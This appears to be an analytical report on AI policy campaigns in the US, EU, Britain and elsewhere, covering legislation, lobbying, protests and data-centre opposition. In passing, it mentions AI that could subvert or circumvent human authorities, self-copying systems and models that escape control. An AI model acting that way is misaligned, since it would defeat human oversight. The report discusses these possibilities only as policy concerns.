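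The letter had no legal force, but passing the bill might have cost Utah federal broadband money under President Trump's December 2025 order. A majority leader from the president's party also had other reasons to avoid a quarrel. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill then died in the Senate, while Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both may be right, because legislators often withdraw bills they expect to fail.

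Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, in the 23 June primary and won by 69.5 percent to 30.5. The White House's opposition to his bill, HB 286, did not turn most Republican primary voters against him. The result does not show that they supported the bill, though, since they may have preferred him for other reasons, including his earlier law that lets people move their data between social networks.

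In January he will join the chamber where the bill failed, and he plans to reintroduce it. Utah legislators are considering whether to require audits as well, and how to prevent a conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked most of a new HB 286, though probably not its child protection plan.

### Colorado and Connecticut

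Opponents can also succeed after a bill has become law, as they did in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 dealt more with AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home than with catastrophic risks. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the Act in court, and the legislature replaced it before any judge had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which relies mainly on notices, on 14 May 2026. The lawsuits probably made the legislature act sooner, but it had already amended the Act once and might have weakened it without them.

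Opponents in Connecticut used their usual tactics but failed to stop SB 5, a broad AI bill. The trade body CCIA objected to it at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026. On 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast. Lamont signed it. CCIA had also campaigned against SB 1047, and the different results may depend on little more than who was governor.

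### From the 99 to 1 vote to the FTC

Companies could defeat state laws much more easily all at once than one by one. CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. That spring, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, where it might have passed without a separate vote.

The moratorium's opponents included child-safety groups, state legislators, attorneys general from both parties and some Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate. She then abandoned the compromise and moved to strike the whole clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

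That figure exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail. The coalition had shown that it could make preemption too politically damaging to include in a budget bill, but many of the 99 would still consider preemption in some other form.

The administration then tried to act alone through Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force against state AI laws. In a framework released on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said the same day that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". CCIA welcomed the framework's urgency, but its head, Matt Schruers, warned that overly restrictive rules might face legal challenge.

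On 1 July, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on their proposed statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would treat state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Colorado's governor had already signed the Act's replacement seven weeks earlier.

None of these documents is a statute, and by late November neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling against a state AI law. The documents have mainly made state legislators worry about lawsuits and lost money.

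### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their first draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, companies would have faced federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and outside verification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these rules with the state laws.

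Accounts differed on how much state law the draft would remove. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not override existing laws such as Illinois's. But Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that it gave away existing and future protections "for nothing in return", and replaced states' minimum standards with a federal maximum.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress to demand the removal of the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent among them. Fiefia signed four months after the White House letter about his bill. The signatories expected technology companies to "weaponize" the clause in court against state measures. Legislators in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts also put pressure on her, telling her that a federal law could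 gut the state's consumer protections.

The bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced on 23 July would have preempted only new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, rather than imposing a general three-year freeze. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect minors. Obernolte nevertheless presented the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

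Some campaigners said the bill's authors had listened to them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in a statement on the website Capitol Releases, and said they followed "substantial engagement and feedback". Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that supported the bill, and CCIA was not among them.

The Hugging Face incident gave the bill publicity, as OpenAI had admitted its part two days before the bill was introduced. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the June draft already included audits and incident reporting, so the incident better explains the attention the bill received than its contents. In September the bill was still in the House Committee on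 Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would leave states much more power, because it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

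Both sides could cite the governors' position of 22 November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks, while states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children. This would protect a law like Colorado's, but catastrophic risk from frontier models is clearly a national risk, so a supporter of Obernolte's July text could fairly claim that the governors had asked for something close to it.

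Congress had not acted by early December. At the panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect one, and Schruers expected some progress but was unsure how much it would cover. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Her party will then have large majorities in both chambers, though Trump can veto the bills they pass.

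The states may act before Congress does. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats increased their governorships to 30 in November and won full control of six more state governments. Each law like SB 53 that these states pass first will give them more to lose from a federal law that limits how strict state laws can be.

### Who changed the texts

The clearest proof that a group influenced a bill is two dated versions of the text and a document identifying who asked for the change. This proof exists for the opponents of SB 53, because the committee's staff attributed the September cuts to them. The evidence is nearly as strong for the business groups and open-source developers whose objections led to the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047, because a co-sponsor's lawyer explained which concerns each change was meant to address.

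The best evidence that supporters influenced legislation comes from the start of the process. The sponsoring groups helped to put both California bills before the legislature, and the duty to publish a safety plan became law. But they share the credit with Newsom's working group and with companies that had already promised to publish such plans voluntarily. The narrowing of the federal preemption clause between June and July 2026 is also strong evidence, because the clause changed in the direction that critics wanted and some of them described talks with its authors. But those critics had an interest in sounding influential, and the state lawmakers, who had asked for the clause to be removed, got only part of what they wanted.

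The November change is harder to credit to any campaign. Trahan had heard the case against preemption since at least June, but she did not propose a floor until 16 days after Democrats won the House and no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats won, their own framework would probably replace her bipartisan deal. Campaigners may have determined what she proposed once the election freed her to change position.

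For most of the organisations involved, there is evidence only that they took part. SB 53's listed supporters include AI for Animals and a council of iron workers, but the list is not evidence that their support changed any legislator's vote. It is also unclear where Trahan got the idea for the new rules on recursive self-improvement. More than a thousand AI company employees had raised the subject of automated AI research in July, four months before she revised her bill. She may have taken the idea from them, from her own staff or from the companies' public boasts about how much of their research AI now does.

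## Campaigns in Europe, Britain and international bodies

A campaign group in the European Union can spend years commenting on drafts, and the work continues after a law has passed, whereas an American campaign can succeed or fail on one governor's signature. The European Commission, the EU's executive, consults the public in writing and then proposes a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the text before negotiating a common version. The law usually leaves much of its detail to guidelines, codes and technical standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for AI. A company that follows an officially approved standard is presumed to comply with the law.

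Campaigners need people who can sit on technical committees for years, a requirement that favours large companies. Election money matters less than in the United States. Britain, for example, caps campaign spending by parties and candidates.

### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and placed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. That November, more than 100 organisations published a joint response calling for bans on face recognition in public places, emotion recognition and predictive policing, and for a right of redress for people harmed by AI. The groups leading the response included European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, and Access Now, which defends rights online worldwide.

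Campaigners won part of what they asked for. The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and requires public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's rights before using them. But police may use live face recognition for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, and the Act exempts national security.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models. The first draft regulated uses of AI, so it largely left out models without a fixed use. FLI argued that the original developer should have duties under the Act, because a small firm that builds on a model cannot fix its flaws. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and other critics of the industry also urged the EU not to exempt these models, though they disagreed with FLI about the risk of human extinction from AI.

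The EU nearly dropped its binding rules for general-purpose AI models in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that hoped to compete with American companies, had lobbied for lighter rules. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding rules and reached a compromise with member governments in December. Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, must normally also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Campaigners and scientists wrote open letters during the negotiations, but Parliament had already voted for such rules in June, so the letters probably did more to strengthen its position than to change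 it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group has an interest in showing that companies dominate, but it counted meetings that the Commission had disclosed. The count is a better measure of access than of influence, since the duties on general-purpose models survived that year.

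### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how a developer should test for severe risks. The Commission's AI Office therefore organised the drafting of a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the writing, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on the drafts.

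Successive drafts shifted the balance between the two families of campaigners. Civil-rights groups objected when the third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks they might consider. The final version of July 2025 names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must address: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must still consider whether their models threaten fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide that they do not.

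Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had separate workshops with the experts while other participants had fewer chances to speak. The complaint about access is fair, although the companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it.

### The Omnibus

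In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk duties as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. It argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were late.

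The 2026 Omnibus postponed most of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. More than 100 civil-society groups and unions had campaigned against the package. The duties on general-purpose models had already started on time in August 2025, so the companies got a delay for only half of the rules they had wanted postponed. The delay mainly affected rules that EDRi and Access Now had fought for, while the rules that mattered most to FLI stayed in force.

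### ControlAI in Westminster

While other groups marched in London, ControlAI arranged private briefings for members of Parliament. It began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. About three staff wrote to politicians, explained the risk of extinction to those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that the campaign had held more than 160 meetings and gained 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of the signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half the politicians ControlAI met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards.

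ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the organisation itself and does not mention a ban. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and growth, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It says Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, which Hansen quotes in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, so a Labour MP who signed was only asking the government to keep the party's promise to voters.

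The post by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds its recruitment among the fastest. The comparison is not independent, because its writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. It also counts devolved politicians for ControlAI but not for Zero Hour, a climate campaign described in the post as ControlAI's closest equivalent. If only MPs and peers are counted, ControlAI still recruited faster, at about 70 a year compared with about 45 for Zero Hour. But Zero Hour asked politicians to support a particular bill, which is harder to agree to. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gathered signatures from 412 MPs from 2005 and ended with the Climate Change Act, whereas ControlAI's campaign had not yet changed any law.

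ControlAI increased its demands on 8 September 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill the group had drafted to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by its capabilities, as an AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition avoids having to measure a machine's intelligence, but a regulator would still have to judge whether a system had these capabilities before it had used them. Ministers would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build superintelligence.

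Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, has led the effort in the Lords. The September letter had fewer signatures than the milder statement had collected from Westminster by May, though ControlAI had much less time to gather them.

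Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, thinks measures milder than a ban fail to address the threat from superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing" about the threat at the end of it. That is too strong, because researchers could use the extra time to find better methods of control. His argument is stronger against a slowdown with no plan for what happens when it ends.

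### The missing British bill

Labour won the 2024 election but did not introduce the promised AI bill, and Burnham had not done so by December 2026. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. It wanted duties proportionate to each system's risks, stronger independent oversight and more transparency, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators, which mostly supervise the organisations that use AI.

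This demand was broader than ControlAI's and was based on human rights, but Lord Alton, who became the committee's chair in 2024, is also on ControlAI's list of supporters. The committee's call is therefore not wholly independent evidence that concern has spread, though it also needed support from members who are not on that list.

Company lobbyists mostly talk to ministers. According to lgonza, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups together had 28. Ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they regulate. But British governments normally control which bills become law, so a minister's support matters far more than a backbencher's signature.

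According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Sobel's backbench bill is unlikely to progress much beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, because bills without government support rarely become law. Amending a government bill is often more promising. In March, Sobel and 11 other MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the government rejected this "kill switch".

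In October, however, the government added its own clause to the same bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. ControlAI's supporters had spent months arguing that the bill should cover advanced AI, but the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had also strengthened the case for this. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

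By 30 November Burnham was using language close to the campaigners'. He told a parliamentary committee that AI able to improve itself without human control would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He prefers to settle international principles before writing a British AI law, and Business Quarter reports no timetable for one. The Compact would include disclosure and outside evaluation, which rank low on the ladder of demands, but no prohibition.

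### Red lines, summits and a draft treaty

The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, a month before FLI's superintelligence statement, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It was organised by the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at Berkeley, all research and policy organisations. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. The call left the choice of red lines to governments, though its organisers suggested prohibiting, for example, AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Even if Burnham's G20 plan succeeds, leaders will not approve it until November 2027, after the call's deadline, and its guardrails are closer to principles than to limits.

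Campaigners have never been guaranteed a place at the international AI summits. Before the first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, more than 100 unions, charities and experts protested that it left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Later hosts invited a wider range of people, but this did not lead to stricter commitments, and the Paris summit of 2025 focused more on investment and less on catastrophic risk.

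The United Nations separates scientific advice on AI from political debate. Its new scientific panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without recommending particular policies. Campaigners can apply to join as experts, but not as representatives of an organisation. Civil-society groups can speak at the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject but do not negotiate binding rules.

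In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the nuclear treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The comparison is useful because advanced AI also depends on scarce equipment that inspectors could look for, namely specialised chips in large data centres. In November 2025, MIRI researchers had proposed an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold for a frontier model.

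The nuclear comparison is weaker on which countries must give something up. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while most others agreed to forgo them. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the United States and China first, because their companies are closest to building it. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to talk about advanced AI, but agreeing to talk is far from accepting inspectors. Miotti suggests starting with bilateral agreements, which would need fewer signatures but would face the same problem if the United States or China refused.

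### Who is missing

Most of the people in this account live in North America or Europe. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) try to measure participation elsewhere. Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions looked for public evidence that civil-society groups were shaping, carrying out or monitoring AI governance between November 2023 and September 2025. In each of four areas, including labour and safety, they recorded at most one example of each of six kinds of activity. A separate indicator covers whether governments give such groups a formal way to take part.

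The researchers assessed 615 initiatives, an average of fewer than five per country out of a possible 24. That suggests low participation in much of the world, but the index doesn't measure how strong participation is, since a country with one active union could receive the same mark for union activity as a country with 50. The index also relies on public documents, so it may miss groups that work quietly because their governments dislike criticism.

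African governments have mostly asked how AI can make their countries richer. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 official speeches and statements, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. Every strategy strongly emphasised development, while six of the 13 national strategies gave little attention to safety. Morocco's and Nigeria's gave it the most. When governments discussed risk, they usually meant disinformation, privacy, bias or lost jobs, and seldom concentration of power or loss of control over advanced systems.

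Iluobe and Selvan partly accept that a government short of hospitals and electricity might reasonably put AI safety second. But they argue that disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm in Africa, and that large technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. Their evidence concerns official priorities and does not show what African campaigners want.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8 percent of the African states measured, and no AI safety institute anywhere on the continent. It calls for an African institute, a yearly African Union forum, and safety tests in more than 25 African languages. These measures are meant to help African countries judge foreign models. A pause in AI development would do little for a country that trains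 no frontier models and cannot yet test the ones its citizens use.

Independent advocacy is hard to find in China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a UN-centred system of AI governance and takes catastrophic risks seriously. Its contributors include Alibaba, Tencent, state telecoms companies, official media and universities, with some foreign academics, but no union or campaign group. The report also supports Chinese diplomacy by criticising export controls and promoting the Chinese government's proposal for a world AI organisation.

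Some Chinese scientists do speak about the danger. Zeng Yi, who led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, studies safety and connects Chinese and foreign researchers. Zeng and Concordia AI both work by advising and persuading officials. Chinese law requires non-profits to register with the state, and many also need an official sponsor, so a group like PauseAI would need approval from the government it wanted to pressure.

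## Protest, local opposition and public opinion

PauseAI can protest in London and San Francisco without a government sponsor, but its marches have been small. News reports often describe a single "AI backlash" that includes these marches, residents' campaigns against data centres, and polls in which most Americans call AI bad for society. The people involved want different things. Most marchers fear that AI will kill everyone, while most of the campaigning residents want to stop a particular data centre. Many people who tell pollsters they dislike AI take no other action.

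### The marches

PauseAI protests only within the law. In late February 2026 it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new British group. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated the crowd at 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported more than 300 marchers and said they wanted company heads to support a pause publicly. The march was tiny by London standards, but a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people. Hundreds marched again in late November, calling for a pause and tighter regulation.

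Stop the AI Race is the main protest organiser in San Francisco. Its leader, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. Nearly 200 people joined the group's first march in March 2026, by his count. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports about 400 at the second, on 11 July. Only dozens came on 17 September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), and about 150 came on 14 November.

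Months of alarming news did not bring bigger crowds to San Francisco. The Hugging Face incident became public five days after the July march, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic nine days before the September march. Scheduling may partly explain the turnout, since the September march fell on a Thursday and the November one was among some 20 rallies held at the same time. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that the Paris rally drew about 100 people, by its organiser's count.

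The group's demands changed too. Until July it asked the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. In September the marchers asked employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, and asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. By November they wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. In remarks carried by the Greek site Zougla (2026), Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the march, made the familiar argument that no single company or country is in a position to slow down alone. A treaty would address that problem, but protesters outside OpenAI's office have even less influence over Xi than over the company.

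### Breaking the law, and breaking with violence

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 after a dispute over tactics with PauseAI. They had belonged to PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said, "I kicked them out" (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The two men protested at OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. In December 2025 he went to jail, accused of defying a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises.

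Pull the Plug also uses direct action. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report, describes four of the group's roughly 300 members disrupting a dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. They unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out, then posted a video on Instagram. In *About Us*, the group says it is non-violent and not against AI. It wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI.

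Events involving Stop AI have raised questions about whether the movement is peaceful. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute, and had reportedly suggested during it that the group give up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

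On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He is charged with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack. According to the group, the suspect, Moreno-Gama, had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. After the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, then stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI also condemned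 the attack, and first said that, as far as it knew, nobody ever associated with the group had been involved. Four days later it said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when moderators told him it would.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues that frightened people will act anyway, and that a peaceful organisation gives them a better option than acting alone. One suspect's case is not enough evidence to show who is right. His posts show that he had come across both groups' arguments, and that moderators in both groups objected to talk of violence. Weiss-Blatt may be partly right, because people who sincerely expect extinction within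 a few years might think the law matters less than usual. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that recruits people to work on AI risk, did not blame the safety community for the attack, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was time to think about how to stop debates about AI safety from inspiring extremism.

Federal and local law enforcement agencies are looking for signs of "anti-tech extremism", according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*, which relays a report by Wired. Civil rights lawyers worry that such monitoring treats strong opinions, including ordinary objections to data centres, as a first step towards violence.

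### Whether protest works

Most of the good evidence on the effects of protest comes from older movements. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam and colleagues, 2013) studied the conservative Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 by comparing places where it rained that day with places where it stayed dry, because rain keeps people at home without changing what they believe. The dry places had bigger rallies and, the next year, more Republican votes. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by roughly two percent in presidential elections. Violent protests in 1968 probably pushed white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide that year's election.

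Radical but nonviolent tactics are harder to judge, because they may make a group unpopular while helping more moderate groups in the same movement. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that actions such as blocking traffic attract publicity but reduce support for the movement responsible. Two years later, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran experiments with 2,772 people on the animal rights and climate movements. When one group used radical tactics, participants saw a more moderate group in the same movement as less extreme and supported it more.

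If that holds for AI, Stop AI's arrests may help PauseAI. But participants in the experiments could easily tell the groups apart because they were given descriptions of them. Few members of the public could distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI, given their similar names. Elmore ran into this problem in April, when she landed in Washington to prepare a lawful demonstration and immediately got questions about the attack on Altman's house.

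There is much less evidence about AI protests, and it consists mostly of recruitment figures. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have helped, but the news was probably the main cause. Sign-ups also don't show whether anyone outside the movement changed their mind. The civil rights and Tea Party protests drew far larger crowds than any AI march so far, so even the encouraging results from studies of them may not apply to AI protests.

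### Data centres

The data centres that train and run AI models are large buildings full of computers. They use a great deal of electricity, and many use water for cooling. PBS reports complaints that they are loud, lower the value of nearby property, drain local water and raise utility bills. The link to household bills made these complaints an election issue in late 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported after votes in Virginia and New Jersey.

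Opposition has grown since. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten opposed having one in their area. Different pollsters ask different questions, so the best evidence of an increase comes from two Annenberg polls reported by PBS, in which opposition rose from 49 percent early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer.

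Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by academic survey researchers, gives the clearest account of why people oppose data centres. In August 2026 the researchers surveyed 1,000 adults, of whom 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities, and asked them to explain why in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, at 28 percent, followed by quality of life at 15 percent. Another 10 percent mentioned utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry, so campaigners for AI oversight cannot count most of these people as supporters.

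They have nevertheless achieved more than the marchers. Truthout, a progressive news site, reports in *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) that more than 500 local jurisdictions had approved moratoria or bans before the November elections. Voters then approved 40 of 41 ballot measures in 13 states. In Alhambra, California, 82 percent backed a ban, and 11 Ohio municipalities passed outright bans. The total includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage, and the syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit gives a different count, of 43 cities that voted for restrictions.

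Local campaigns can put pressure on a town council, which has the power to refuse a building permit. Residents can pack its meetings and vote out its members. Stop the AI Race lacks this advantage because no council can make OpenAI test a model. Pressure can also reach state governments. Governor Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

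Texas Governor Greg Abbott called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some, and that officials then shut down the automatic permit system. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

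### Joining local complaints to AI oversight

National groups have tried to recruit from this opposition. On 20 October Irreplaceable, the new campaign founded by climate, civil rights and union leaders, organised a walkout in 50 cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development and rules from Congress. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes a protest of about two dozen people outside OpenAI in San Francisco, where one sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Pull the Plug called a march in London for 5 December that would similarly combine concerns about data centres, surveillance, copyright and regulation.

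The same idea has reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres, which they tie to the safety of humanity. Of the proposals to come out of this opposition, a national moratorium would do the most to slow AI down. AI companies need ever more computing power to train larger models, so a halt to construction would eventually slow them, whereas a ban in one town mostly sends the data centre to another. Neither a local ban nor a national moratorium would require anyone to test a model or report one that escapes.

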